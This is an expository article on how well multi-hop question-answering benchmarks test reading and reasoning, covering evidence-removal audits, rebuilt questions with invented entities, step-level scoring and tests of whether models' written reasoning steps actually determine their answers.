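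The Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) is the average share of needed pieces of evidence whose removal makes a model fail, among the questions it gets right with the full context. Let $I^+$ be the set of those questions and $H_i$ the needed pieces for question $i$. Let $D_{ih}$ be 1 if the model still answers question $i$ correctly without piece $h$, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{BNR} = \frac{1}{|I^+|} \sum_{i \in I^+} \frac{1}{|H_i|} \sum_{h \in H_i} (1 - D_{ih})$$

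Suppose a model answers three questions about the lighthouses:

| Question | Needed pieces | With the full context | Removals that make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the designer of the Harrow Lighthouse grow up? | 2 | Right | 1 |
| In which county did she grow up? | 3 | Right | 3 |
| Which lighthouse is older, Harrow or Corran? | 2 | Wrong | Not counted |

The shares for the first two questions are 1/2 and 1, so the BNR is 75%. The third question doesn't count because the model got it wrong even with all the evidence. Averaging within each question first keeps long chains from dominating the result. Pooling the five removals would have given a rate of 4/5, or 80%.

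As a control, Tao and colleagues removed unneeded text of similar length. For MuSiQue, its length had to be within 5% or five tokens (words or parts of words) of the removed evidence's length, whichever was larger. The control text could come from several places, so the control matches the amount of missing text but not its position.

### Three models on five benchmarks

The audit used 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, FalseCoTQA and Plausible Distractors. Plausible Distractors consists of HotpotQA questions with the fake chains of Bhuiya and colleagues. The audit removed one whole supporting paragraph at a time from MuSiQue, but only the marked sentences from one article at a time from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The false chains stayed in the text throughout.

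The table gives averages for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. The first three columns show accuracy on all questions, and the BNR covers only questions the model answered correctly with the full context.

| Benchmark | Full context | Unneeded text removed | One needed piece removed | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% | 27.4% |
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% | 16.6% |
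| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% | 17.0% |
| FalseCoTQA | 63.8% | 59.9% | 36.3% | 43.5% |
| Plausible Distractors | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% | 48.9% |

The three models behaved similarly, with rates from 15.6% to 17.2% on HotpotQA, for example. MuSiQue's rate is about ten points higher than those of the other two standard benchmarks. Its filter against skipped steps may have helped a little, but the difference may also arise because MuSiQue questions lose a whole paragraph rather than a few sentences.

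Some failures are not caused by missing evidence, since models also make errors when only unneeded text is removed. On MuSiQue, this made between 2% and 3% of correct answers wrong. The effect was larger on FalseCoTQA, where DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 63.0% to 55.8%, so part of that benchmark's higher BNR may come from general sensitivity to changes in the text.

The results also depend on the prompt, which instructed the models to answer from the passages and output only the answer, without mentioning that the passages might be insufficient. A model that would have pointed out the gap in a normal conversation may have guessed here. The audit therefore measures how often models can recover the answer, but provides little evidence about whether they notice that something is missing.

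### Which fact was missing?

If the bridge sentence is removed, a model can still get the answer right by using only the sentence that contains it. If that sentence is removed instead, a model that answers correctly must have remembered the answer, guessed it or found it elsewhere in the text.

A model may be able to answer the HotpotQA question about Corliss Archer when either of the two paragraphs it needs is removed. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on filtering search results for such questions, points out that the paragraph with the answer is about Shirley Temple, whose name isn't in the question. Without the paragraph on *Kiss and Tell*, a model can still pick the only actress in the text who held a government position. Without Temple's paragraph, it can't find the position in the text, but it may already know about her later career.

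Tao and colleagues average over all removals and don't report the two cases separately. Separate results would make the BNR much easier to interpret, and they would need no new runs because each removal was scored individually. Some of the split can be worked out from the averages.

Imagine a model that knows nothing beyond the text and always uses a shortcut in the last sentence. On a two-hop question, it fails when the answer sentence is missing and succeeds when the bridge is missing. Its BNR is therefore 50%, even though it never connects two facts. (The DiRe probe would count this model's entire score as disconnected.) On three-hop questions its rate would be 33%, and on four-hop questions 25%. For the mix of questions in the MuSiQue audit, which has 430 with two hops, 244 with three and 116 with four, the average is

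$$\frac{430 \times \frac{1}{2} + 244 \times \frac{1}{3} + 116 \times \frac{1}{4}}{790} \approx 41\%$$

The measured rate on MuSiQue was 27.4%. Shortcuts in the last paragraph alone can't explain a rate this low, so the models must also have answered many questions correctly without the paragraph that contained the answer.

The same reasoning gives a rough minimum for HotpotQA. Each question has two possible removals and the average failure rate is 16.6%, so the two failure rates add up to 33.2%. Even if every failure came from removing the answer sentence, the models still answered correctly at least two thirds of the time without it.

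That estimate assumes that only one of the two gold paragraphs contains the answer, which isn't always true. *Verification Without Sufficiency* checked 700 HotpotQA questions and found the answer in exactly one gold paragraph for 502 of them (72%). Overall, 58% of the gold paragraphs contained the answer, which implies that about 155 questions had it in both paragraphs and about 43 had it in neither, as happens with yes/no questions. If Tao and colleagues' sample had the same mix, and the models never failed on questions with the answer in both paragraphs or neither, all the failures would be on the 72% with a single answer paragraph. The models would then still have recovered the answer after at least $1 - 0.332/0.72 \approx 54\%$ of the removals that took out the answer sentence.

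Some of those answers were probably still in the text. The HotpotQA removals left the unmarked sentences of the same paragraph in place, and a distractor can repeat a fact, as the one calling Joe Diffie a country singer did. Guessing also helps with comparison questions, which usually have two possible answers. But these explanations seem unlikely to cover more than half of the cases, so the models probably answered many of the questions from memory.

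The BNR of 48.9% on Plausible Distractors is almost exactly what the model with a shortcut and no memory would get. But a model that failed half the time after either removal would get the same rate, so the rate alone doesn't show that the tested models relied on a shortcut and had no memory.

### What a question alone can reveal

The simplest way to test whether a model answers from memory is to remove the whole text. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) did this for five benchmarks in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* and also tried removing the question. They kept each model's design but trained it on mismatched data, for example by pairing passages with random questions.

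| Benchmark | Complete input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |

SQuAD was the hardest dataset to answer from partial input, and Kaushik and Lipton credit its span format, which forces a model to use the passage. The Children's Book Test gives 20 sentences from a story and blanks out a word in the next one. When the missing word was a verb or preposition, one of Kaushik and Lipton's models did slightly better without the story than with it. In Who-did-What, a model must fill in a person's name missing from a news report by reading another article on the same events. Who-did-What keeps real names in the text, whereas the CNN dataset replaces them with placeholders. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models did so well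 on Who-did-What with partial input because they had memorized facts about particular people.

They recommend that every new benchmark report how well models do without the question and without the passage, and how much of the passage a model needs. The first recommendation has become more important. In 2018, a model given only the question had learned little beyond the benchmark's own training questions, but current language models have been trained on much of the material that the questions are about.

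In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models only the questions from three multi-hop benchmarks. Kim and colleagues did the same with GPT-4o mini, and with GPT-5 on MuSiQue. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for some of these models.

| Model | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 | 26 | 9 | Fang and colleagues |
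| Qwen3-32B | 28 | 26 | 12 | Fang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33 | 39 | 17 | Fang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 41 | 27 | Fang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1 | 29.4 | 13.1 | Kim and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 25.0 | Kim and colleagues |

(The two groups used different samples, so the GPT-4o and GPT-5 scores on MuSiQue don't show that the newer model knows less.)

Even 41% is well below the share of HotpotQA answers that survived a removal in the audit, which was more than 80%. But a question-only test demands more of a model's memory, because the model has to recall every fact in the chain. After a single removal, it needs only the missing fact, and the remaining text gives it clues. If it reads that Ada Brandt grew up in Tolm and remembers that she designed the lighthouse, it can answer without having memorized where she grew up. Question-only scores therefore understate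 how much memory can help in the audit.

Fang and colleagues also tested for memorized answers when the models had the text. They had GPT-4o rewrite questions so that the original answer should no longer be correct, and allowed the models to say they didn't know. On HotpotQA, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer 40% of the time, GPT-4o 18% and DeepSeek V3 13%. Fang and colleagues attribute this to memorized answers, but single-sentence shortcuts would have the same effect. A model that answers the Tolm question by looking for a childhood home would still say "Tolm" if the question asked about someone who did *not* design the lighthouse.

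### Combining facts from memory

A model can answer correctly from memory without having memorized the answer. It may recall one fact and use it to recall a second, combining facts from memory rather than from the text, as the benchmark was designed to require.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested whether models can combine facts from memory, with no text to read and without writing out any steps. One question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model should recall the year and then the host. But "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" appear together in many texts, so a model could answer from that association and ignore the Olympics. To rule this out, the researchers excluded questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared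 together in the training data.

*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models reason in several steps, reports that performance fell by nearly a factor of three without these direct associations. It also reports that a model's internal activity contained a representation of the bridge entity when the model combined two facts, but not when it used a shortcut.

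Newer models are better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a set of experiments posted in 2026, uses questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The questions are unusual enough to make memorized answers unlikely, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. Gemini got those scores with a list of numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which may give a model more room for computation. Without the list, it scored 46% and 18%. There is a small chance that Gemini's figures are too high, because the experimenter couldn't switch off its written reasoning. The experimenter counted any response that showed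 reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning may have stayed hidden.

When needed evidence is removed, a model can still answer by combining a fact from memory with one from the remaining text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) provides the closest evidence on this, from tests of models such as GPT-4o that were trained on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models learned the invented facts in training rather than reading them in a supplied text. Still, a model that fills a gap in the text this way has combined two facts, even though its answer lowers the BNR. A low BNR is therefore a reason to distrust the benchmark as a test of reading, but it doesn't prove that a model can't reason in several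 steps.

### Questions about invented people

Tao and colleagues rewrote the 790 MuSiQue questions so that models couldn't answer them from memory. Their method, REALHOP, uses language models for most of the writing.

Their main example concerns a museum that displays a manuscript, which a reader identifies through its writer and the writer's father. The method changes such a question as follows:

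1. It replaces the names in the question, the needed facts and the answer. Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, his son's manuscript *River Notes* becomes *Winter Letters*, and the North Museum becomes the Harbor Museum. The relations between them stay the same.
2. It splits some of the facts in two. One sentence gives the manuscript's entry number in an exhibition catalogue, and another gives the museum for that entry. Neither sentence is enough to connect the manuscript with the museum. At least half of the hops in each question need such a split, including the last one.
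3. It adds complete paths to wrong answers. Evan's nephew also wrote a manuscript, *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at the West Museum. A model can no longer pick the only museum with a manuscript and has to check who is Evan's son.
4. It inserts the new sentences into the existing passages and leaves the original text in order. The original passages still describe the real entities, but the invented answer doesn't appear in them.

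The competing paths are either strict or flexible. A strict path differs from the correct one only at the hop it is meant to protect. To protect the fact about who wrote the manuscript, a strict path could have Evan's son *translate* another manuscript, which a different museum displays. Each hop must have at least one complete strict path. A flexible path may instead differ from the correct one at a later hop, as long as the question doesn't become ambiguous.

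Programs and language models then checked the text for missing facts, unclear references and unintended correct answers. Human reviewers accepted 98 of 100 sampled questions and rejected the other two, in which a pronoun referred to the wrong thing. Tao and colleagues didn't use the removal test to choose questions, so the high BNR doesn't come from keeping only questions that passed it.

### From 27% to 94%

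On the rebuilt questions, the average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, with little difference between the models. Accuracy with the full context fell from 86–89% to 68.5–83.5%.

The BNR counts only correctly answered questions, so it could have risen just because the models now failed the questions they used to answer from memory. Tao and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation using only the questions that each model answered correctly in both versions (482 to 599 per model). The BNR still rose by 67 to 70 points, about as much as in the original calculation.

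Removing unneeded text did more harm than before, but not nearly enough to explain the change. The models kept 90% to 93% of their correct answers after these control removals, but only about 6% after a needed paragraph was removed.

The BNR on the rebuilt questions is far above the 41% that a model with a last-paragraph shortcut and no memory would get. If removing the answer paragraph always makes a model fail, a BNR of 94.4% means that removing an earlier paragraph also made the models fail about 90% of the time.

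Many of these failures probably happen because removing a paragraph breaks the correct path but can leave a competing path complete, with a convincing wrong answer at its end. Even with the full context, between 64% and 70% of the models' mistakes exactly matched the answer at the end of a competing path. However, a removal can also break a competing path if the removed paragraph contains part of it.

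Older models did much worse on the rebuilt questions. GPT-4o fell from 62.6% to 17.8% and DeepSeek R1 from 79.3% to 31.5%. The rebuilt questions are therefore harder, but Tao and colleagues didn't measure the BNR for these older models, so the drops don't show how much the models had relied on shortcuts.

### Which change made the difference?

Tao and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on the 73 questions left after they removed the defective ones from their sample of 80. The first of four versions had the invented names and split facts but no competing paths. The second and third each added one kind of competing path, and the fourth had both kinds.

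| Version of the questions | Accuracy, six older models | Accuracy, three current models | BNR, three current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 65.5% | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| Invented names and split facts | 58.8% | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| With flexible paths | 34.2% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| With strict paths | 25.3% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| With both | 19.5% | 82.8% | 91.3% |

The first change raised the BNR by 35 points while barely affecting accuracy, so a benchmark can become a much better test of whether models need the evidence without becoming much harder. The invented names probably raised the BNR by preventing models from answering from memory, since no model can have learned where *Winter Letters* is on display. The split facts may also have contributed, but Tao and colleagues didn't test the invented names without them.

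The second row also helps separate memory from shortcuts. On this mix of questions, the model with a shortcut and no memory would again score about 41%. The current models scored 57.9%, gaining 17 of the 59 points possible above that. By this estimate, they failed after only about three in ten removals of an earlier paragraph. So when they couldn't remember the answer, they could usually still find it without one of the earlier facts, provided the text offered no competing path.

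Adding either kind of path closed most of that gap. By the same estimate, the failure rate after removing an earlier paragraph was about 85% with either kind of path. The strict paths were harder for the older models, but with only 73 questions, the difference in BNR between 85.2% and 86.8% is too small to be meaningful.

Invented names and competing paths therefore solve different problems. Invented names stop a model from supplying the missing fact from memory, and competing paths stop it from choosing an answer by type alone. This fits the results on Plausible Distractors, where BNR reached only 48.9%. That dataset has competing paths but uses real names in its correct answers.

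Tao and colleagues acknowledge that questions about invented people with planned chains of facts don't cover the range of things that people want to know. A system also gets no credit on these questions for using what it already knows, though it is supposed to do so when it answers questions about real documents.

### Questions without marked evidence

MuSiQue marks the paragraphs needed for each step of a question, but most question sets don't. Tao and colleagues tried their method on 81 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that links each question to Wikipedia articles without marking which sentences matter. A language model worked out a chain of facts for each question and quoted a sentence for each step.

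On the original questions, the three models averaged between 97.5% and 98.8% with the full articles, and the BNR was only 7% to 8%. Memory may explain much of the low BNR, but so may repetition in the articles, which often state a fact in several places. Removing the quoted text and some matching mentions may have left other text that leads to the answer. Because the BNR depends on how thoroughly a removal deletes a fact, the 7% to 8% isn't comparable with the 27.4% for MuSiQue. After rebuilding, the rate was about 89%.

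### Sixteen models on long documents

For their longest test, Tao and colleagues wrote 216 questions with invented chains and scattered the evidence through documents from LongBench v2, a multiple-choice benchmark of questions about long texts. The prompts range from about 11,000 to about 575,000 tokens. They gave the questions to 16 models, three times as short-answer questions and once as multiple-choice questions. The table shows 9 of the 16 models.

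| Model | LongBench v2 questions, multiple choice | Rebuilt questions, multiple choice | Rebuilt questions, short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4% | 94.4% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1% | 75.5% | 64.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% | 64.8% | 54.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.8% | 79.6% | 52.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 68.1% | 50.0% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.2% | 38.9% | 29.5% |
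| Qwen 3.7 Max | 62.5% | 35.2% | 26.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58.3% | 49.5% | 26.1% |

The best and worst of the 16 models were 13.9 points apart on the LongBench v2 questions and 59.2 points apart on the rebuilt questions in the same multiple-choice format. Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked first on the original questions but twelfth on the short-answer version. The short-answer rankings were fairly stable, since the scores of 15 of the 16 models varied by no more than about six points across three runs.

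The larger gap shows that the new questions distinguish better between models, but multi-hop reasoning may not be the only reason. A model could also score higher because it is better at searching a long document or resisting misleading sentences. The two sets also differ in subject and difficulty, because the original questions guided only the style of the new ones.

Removing evidence tests this more directly. Gemini 3.6 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max had a BNR between 96.5% and 98.1% on the rebuilt questions. Those rates cover at most 89, 70 and 58 questions respectively, because the models got most of the others wrong. Nobody has reported the rate for Claude Opus 5, which got far more of the questions right.

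A cruder test shows that some long-document questions depend little on any one place in the text. Tao and colleagues removed a random stretch of 20% of the context, three times per question. If an answer depended on a single place, each removal would have a 20% chance of deleting it, and the answer would survive all three with a probability of $0.8^3$, or about 51%. On a sample of 100 LongBench v2 questions, between 75% and 82% of the correct answers survived. Either the documents contain the evidence more than once, or the models could often do without it. Some of the surviving answers will also have been lucky guesses, because the questions are multiple choice.

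### What a failure says about the model's reasoning

Tao and colleagues state that the BNR measures whether a correct answer stays correct after evidence is removed, not whether the model used the fact internally. These can differ, because a model may use the sentence about Ada Brandt when it is there and answer from memory when it isn't. A model may also depend on a sentence without reasoning from it, for example because it picks the town whose surrounding paragraphs share the most words with the question.

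The rate also depends on what counts as one piece of evidence, which language model grades the answers, and how many runs are done. Most published rates come from a single run per condition. On the rebuilt MuSiQue questions, each removal takes out a whole paragraph, so the test can't show whether a model needed both halves of a split fact.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* that accuracy doesn't show whether a model used memorized knowledge or reasoning, and they look inside models for signs of the difference. For instance, they measure how widely a model spreads its attention over the input at each layer, and compare the patterns across 24 benchmarks. They use these patterns to describe how models process different tasks and make no causal claims, so the patterns can't establish that a model used a particular sentence to reach its answer.

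## Does checking the intermediate steps show how a model reached its answer?

Another method is to score the intermediate steps as well as the answer, without removing any evidence from the text. If a model answers "Tolm" to the lighthouse question, we can also check whether it identifies Ada Brandt as the designer. This requires a benchmark with labels for the steps, which can be supporting sentences, sub-questions with their answers, or relations between entities.

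### One question with three sets of labels

A question in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a benchmark by Ho and colleagues, asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. One paragraph names his father, the 6th Earl, and another names the 6th Earl's father, the 5th Earl. The question doesn't mention the father. Ho and colleagues produced questions like this one using 28 logical rules, such as the rule that a father's father is a grandfather.

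| Kind of label | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting sentence | The sentence naming the 7th Earl's parents | The sentence naming the 6th Earl's parents |
| Sub-question and answer | Who was the 7th Earl's father? The 6th Earl | Who was the 6th Earl's father? The 5th Earl |
| Relation | (7th Earl, father, 6th Earl) | (6th Earl, father, 5th Earl) |

(The benchmark supplies the sentences and relations. The sub-questions just reword the relations.)

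Supporting sentences are the least informative of these labels. The sentence about the 7th Earl's parents also names his mother's father, so a model looking for the wrong grandfather would also select it. Models can also find most supporting sentences without connecting them, as XLNet did on HotpotQA. Sub-questions and relations are more informative because each tests for one particular fact. MuSiQue already has sub-questions because its questions were built from them, but HotpotQA's had to be written afterwards.

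Step labels can also be too specific, because people can divide the same reasoning in different ways. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, had two language models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, work out the steps for 6,550 questions. Both models had the correct answer and the same evidence, but they agreed on the number of dependent steps for only 65.6% of the questions. Some of the disagreement is probably error, but a model that reasons validly in different steps from the labelled ones could still lose marks for them.

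### Right answers with wrong parts

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer … Sub-Questions?*, split each of 1,000 bridge questions from HotpotQA into two parts. A program proposed the parts, and people corrected them and discarded questions that needed only one hop.

One question asks when Guns N' Roses did a promo for the movie in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective. The bridge part asks which movie that is, and the answer is *End of Days*. The final part asks what year the band performed a promo for *End of Days*, and the answer is 1999. A model answered the whole question and the final part correctly, but answered the bridge part with *True Lies*.

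Tang and colleagues tested DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA, three systems from 2019. They scored the answers by exact match and by a more lenient rule that accepts, for example, "1986 to 2013" for "from 1986 to 2013". The table covers only the full questions that each system answered correctly.

| System | Some part wrong (exact) | Some part wrong (lenient) | Only the bridge part wrong (lenient) | Final part wrong (lenient) |
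|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 60.4% | 48.9% | 23.1% | 25.9% |
| DecompRC | 50.4% | 38.4% | 22.3% | 16.1% |
| CogQA | 49.8% | 38.9% | 24.7% | 14.2% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that the systems had learned to match words near the answer instead of following the steps. The cases where the systems got only the bridge part wrong fit this explanation. A system that looks for a year near "Guns N' Roses" can answer without identifying the movie the question is about.

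Skipping the first step doesn't explain the cases in the last column. The final sub-question names the movie and has the same answer as the whole question, so a system that had skipped the first step should still get it right. These failures more likely come from the wording, because the systems were trained on long two-step questions and not on the sub-questions. Unfamiliar wording may have caused some of the bridge failures too, so the share of correct answers with a wrong sub-answer overstates how often the systems skipped a step.

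Comparing the questions the systems got right with those they got wrong, in the same data, depends less on the overall failure rate. If the systems had needed the bridge entity, they should have identified it much more often for the questions they got right. Under lenient scoring, they identified it for 68% to 73% of those questions and 56% to 66% of the others, a difference of only 7 to 11 points for each system. Wording problems would blur a real connection, but the figures show little sign that the systems found the year by finding the movie.

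The opposite failure was less common. For 4.0% to 4.5% of all the questions, a system got both parts right under lenient scoring but the whole question wrong. So a system that can find two facts separately may still fail to combine them.

### Asking for relations

2WikiMultiHopQA also scores systems on producing the relations that lead to the answer. Ho and colleagues gave 100 questions to their baseline model and to graduate students.

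| F1 on 100 questions | Answer | Supporting sentences | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 58.5 | 69.9 | 16.7 |
| People (average) | 82.3 | 92.6 | 75.6 |

The model was far better at marking sentences than at stating the relations it should have learned from them. On the full test set, it produced exactly the right relations for only 1.1% of questions. Producing relations was a separate and harder task, so the model may have reasoned correctly more often than that. Even the students got all the relations exactly right only 58% of the time. Ho and colleagues suspect that people often used a different name for an entity than the label did.

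Some labels also lack support in the text. The relations come from Wikidata, and a program accepted a relation if the right name appeared in the article. According to one label, Hrant Dink was Rakel Dink's spouse, but the marked sentence only describes her as head of the Hrant Dink Foundation. Ho and colleagues found such mismatches in 8 of 100 sampled questions.

### Does training on the steps help?

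A model might rely less on shortcuts if it learns the intermediate steps together with the answers. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering* (2023) tested this by training BigBird, a language model for long texts, on 2WikiMultiHopQA in four ways.

The shortcut in this experiment was the answer's position, which in this benchmark is often the first sentence of a paragraph. The researchers added an unrelated sentence to each paragraph to disrupt this pattern. They also changed questions such as "Who was born first?" to "Who was born later?" and replaced each bridge question with a sub-question.

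| Trained on | Exact match, original | Relative drop with added sentences | Exact match, modified questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 72.0 | 13.4% | 37.1 |
| Answers and sentences | 72.8 | 11.0% | 34.3 |
| Answers and relations | 72.3 | 7.7% | 32.7 |
| All three | 73.6 | 8.9% | 34.2 |

Training on relations nearly halved the drop in performance caused by the added sentences, but a model that relies less on the first sentence of a paragraph may still skip a hop. The benefit also didn't carry over to a set of HotpotQA questions with labelled relations, where training on relations increased the drop from 3.0% to 6.7%. However, that set had only 917 questions, and the model rarely got the relations right.

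None of the training on intermediate steps helped with the modified questions. The model trained on answers and relations identified the relations correctly for 6,851 of the 12,576 modified questions. It answered 32.8% of those correctly, compared with 32.7% of all the modified questions, so identifying the relations correctly made almost no difference to its accuracy. For example, it could correctly label Philip III of France as the father of Charles of Valois and still fail when asked who Charles's father was.

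One reason may be that the two tasks had different forms. For relations, the model received a pair of names and chose a label, while for answers it had to find a span that fitted a question. The relations also leave out part of the reasoning in comparison questions. Two people's birth dates don't depend on whether the question asks who was born earlier or later, so a model that ignores the word "later" can get both relations right and the answer wrong.

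### Where four-hop chains break

*Omanic* has 967 expert-reviewed test questions, each with four hops and an answer for every hop. It provides no passages, so it tests recall and calculation instead of extractive question answering, but it can show whether recent language models combine facts learned in training.

One question asks which political party was founded in the country of *Candida*'s author a certain number of years before 1968. The number of years equals the number of three-person committees that can be formed from seven people. The answers to the steps are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35, and Fine Gael. Models choose from four options, and the table shows their accuracy with and without written reasoning. When answering a step separately, the models received the correct answers to the earlier steps.

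| Model | Written reasoning | Whole question | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 49.2% | 85.6% | 87.0% | 84.8% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 70.8% | 93.8% | 95.7% | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 55.4% | 90.6% | 88.3% | 87.5% | 68.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 73.1% | 93.6% | 95.9% | 93.4% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | No | 44.9% | 89.4% | 87.4% | 86.0% | 66.2% |
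| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Yes | 72.6% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 91.7% | 78.4% |

The best score on whole questions among all the models tested was 77.0%, by Claude Opus 4.1 with written reasoning.

Models make errors most often at the fourth and last step of a chain, mostly because that step is harder rather than because of earlier mistakes. When models without written reasoning had to use their own earlier answers, their error rate at step 4 averaged 33.0%, only 4.7 points higher than when they were given the correct ones. In the example, the last step requires a model to subtract 35 from 1968 and know which Irish party was founded in 1933.

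When models got all four steps right separately, they still answered only about 60% of the whole questions correctly without written reasoning. Writing out the steps raised this by about 22 points, so the models often had the facts they needed but didn't combine them when answering directly. When they got three of the four steps wrong, written reasoning made almost no difference.

### When the written steps and the answer disagree

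If a model writes out its reasoning, we can check the stated steps instead of asking about each one separately. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) had people check the steps in 2,598 responses by three small models to questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA.

The reviewers first removed questions whose text didn't lead clearly to the reference answer. This excluded 22 of 300 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, 67 of 400 from HotpotQA and 345 of 600 from MuSiQue. The MuSiQue figure is far higher than the 9% defect rate that Tao and colleagues found, partly because their audit looked for defects only in questions that most models had failed. The reviewers here were also strict, rejecting questions if the text left out a link between two facts, even if a reader could guess it.

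In 145 of the responses, the text supported every step, but the reasoning did not address the question or did not establish the answer given. One question asks which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. The model correctly worked out that the director of *Moonstruck* was born earlier, then answered "Please Give". In 69 of the 145 cases, the written steps led to the right answer but the model gave a different one, so the steps did not determine its answer.

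A correct answer can also follow faulty steps. At least 200 of the 2,114 correct answers (9%) came with reasoning that had an unsupported step, missed the question or didn't establish the answer. Even when every step is right, Chu and colleagues' labels don't show whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that the model used it to reach its answer.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

To test faithfulness, researchers change a written step and see whether the answer changes with it. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran this test on 12 models and four tasks. In one task, a model checks a claim by answering yes/no sub-questions, and a fixed rule determines which verdict should follow from those answers. The models' verdicts matched their sub-answers about 70% of the time on average. The verdicts both matched the original sub-answers and changed correctly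 after the researchers edited them only about 46% of the time.

The models could judge 82% of the claims correctly without sub-questions, so they may often have reached the verdict directly. Some may also have had trouble applying the rule. When Somov and colleagues had a program apply it instead, most of the gap between the two figures disappeared.

Editing the text has a drawback, because a model can read the edited step and adjust to it even if its original answer didn't depend on that step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, therefore changed the model's internal activity and left its written text as it was. Their puzzles required models to follow two to six invented facts and write down the result of each step. For each step, they did the following:

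1. They changed one fact so that the step would give a different name, and recorded the model's internal activity as it wrote that name.
2. They ran the original puzzle again and inserted the recorded activity where the model had written the original name.
3. They checked whether the final answer changed to the one that followed from the new name.

Inserting internal activity changed Qwen3-4B's answer as predicted for 76.9% of steps, compared with 11.3% when the activity was inserted at an unrelated place. Editing the text changed the answer for 88.2% of steps, so the text test seems to overstate how much written steps matter. The internal test may understate it, since inserting the activity for a changed fact altered only 83% of answers.

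The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its written steps. Its rate was 68% on two-step puzzles and 30% on six-step puzzles, even when counting only runs with a correct answer. A correct chain of six steps from this model is therefore weak evidence that it used all six. Both models are small, and solving these puzzles is much simpler than reading an article.

Training can weaken the connection between written steps and answers. Developers often train models by rewarding correct final answers, regardless of the reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B this way on 40 kinds of puzzle and math problem. They cut its reasoning short at different points to measure how much its answer depended on the rest. With training, the reasoning became less important to the answer on 19 of the 40 tasks,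 and on some tasks the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote any reasoning.

On the tasks where the reasoning mattered least, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. Training on a reading benchmark with single-sentence shortcuts may also produce reasoning that matters little, because a model can earn the reward for a correct answer without using the steps it writes. Yu and colleagues remedied this by either training on a small set of good worked examples first or adding a reward for reasoning that affects the answer.

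## Which measurements show that a benchmark resists shortcuts?

Researchers can calculate several scores from the same answers, and the scores may disagree about whether a benchmark has shortcuts. Four invented questions are enough to show how. Each needs a bridge sentence, such as the one naming Ada Brandt as the lighthouse's designer, and an answer sentence, such as the one about her growing up in Tolm. A model answers each question three times:

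| Question | Full text | Without the bridge sentence | Without the answer sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Q2 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Q3 | Right | Right | Right |
| Q4 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

The model seems to answer Q1 with a single-sentence shortcut. It seems to need both sentences for Q2, and it probably answers Q3 from prior knowledge. The Q4 result is odder, but it can occur if the bridge sentence mentions a second town and the model copies that town's name.

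### One set of answers, several scores

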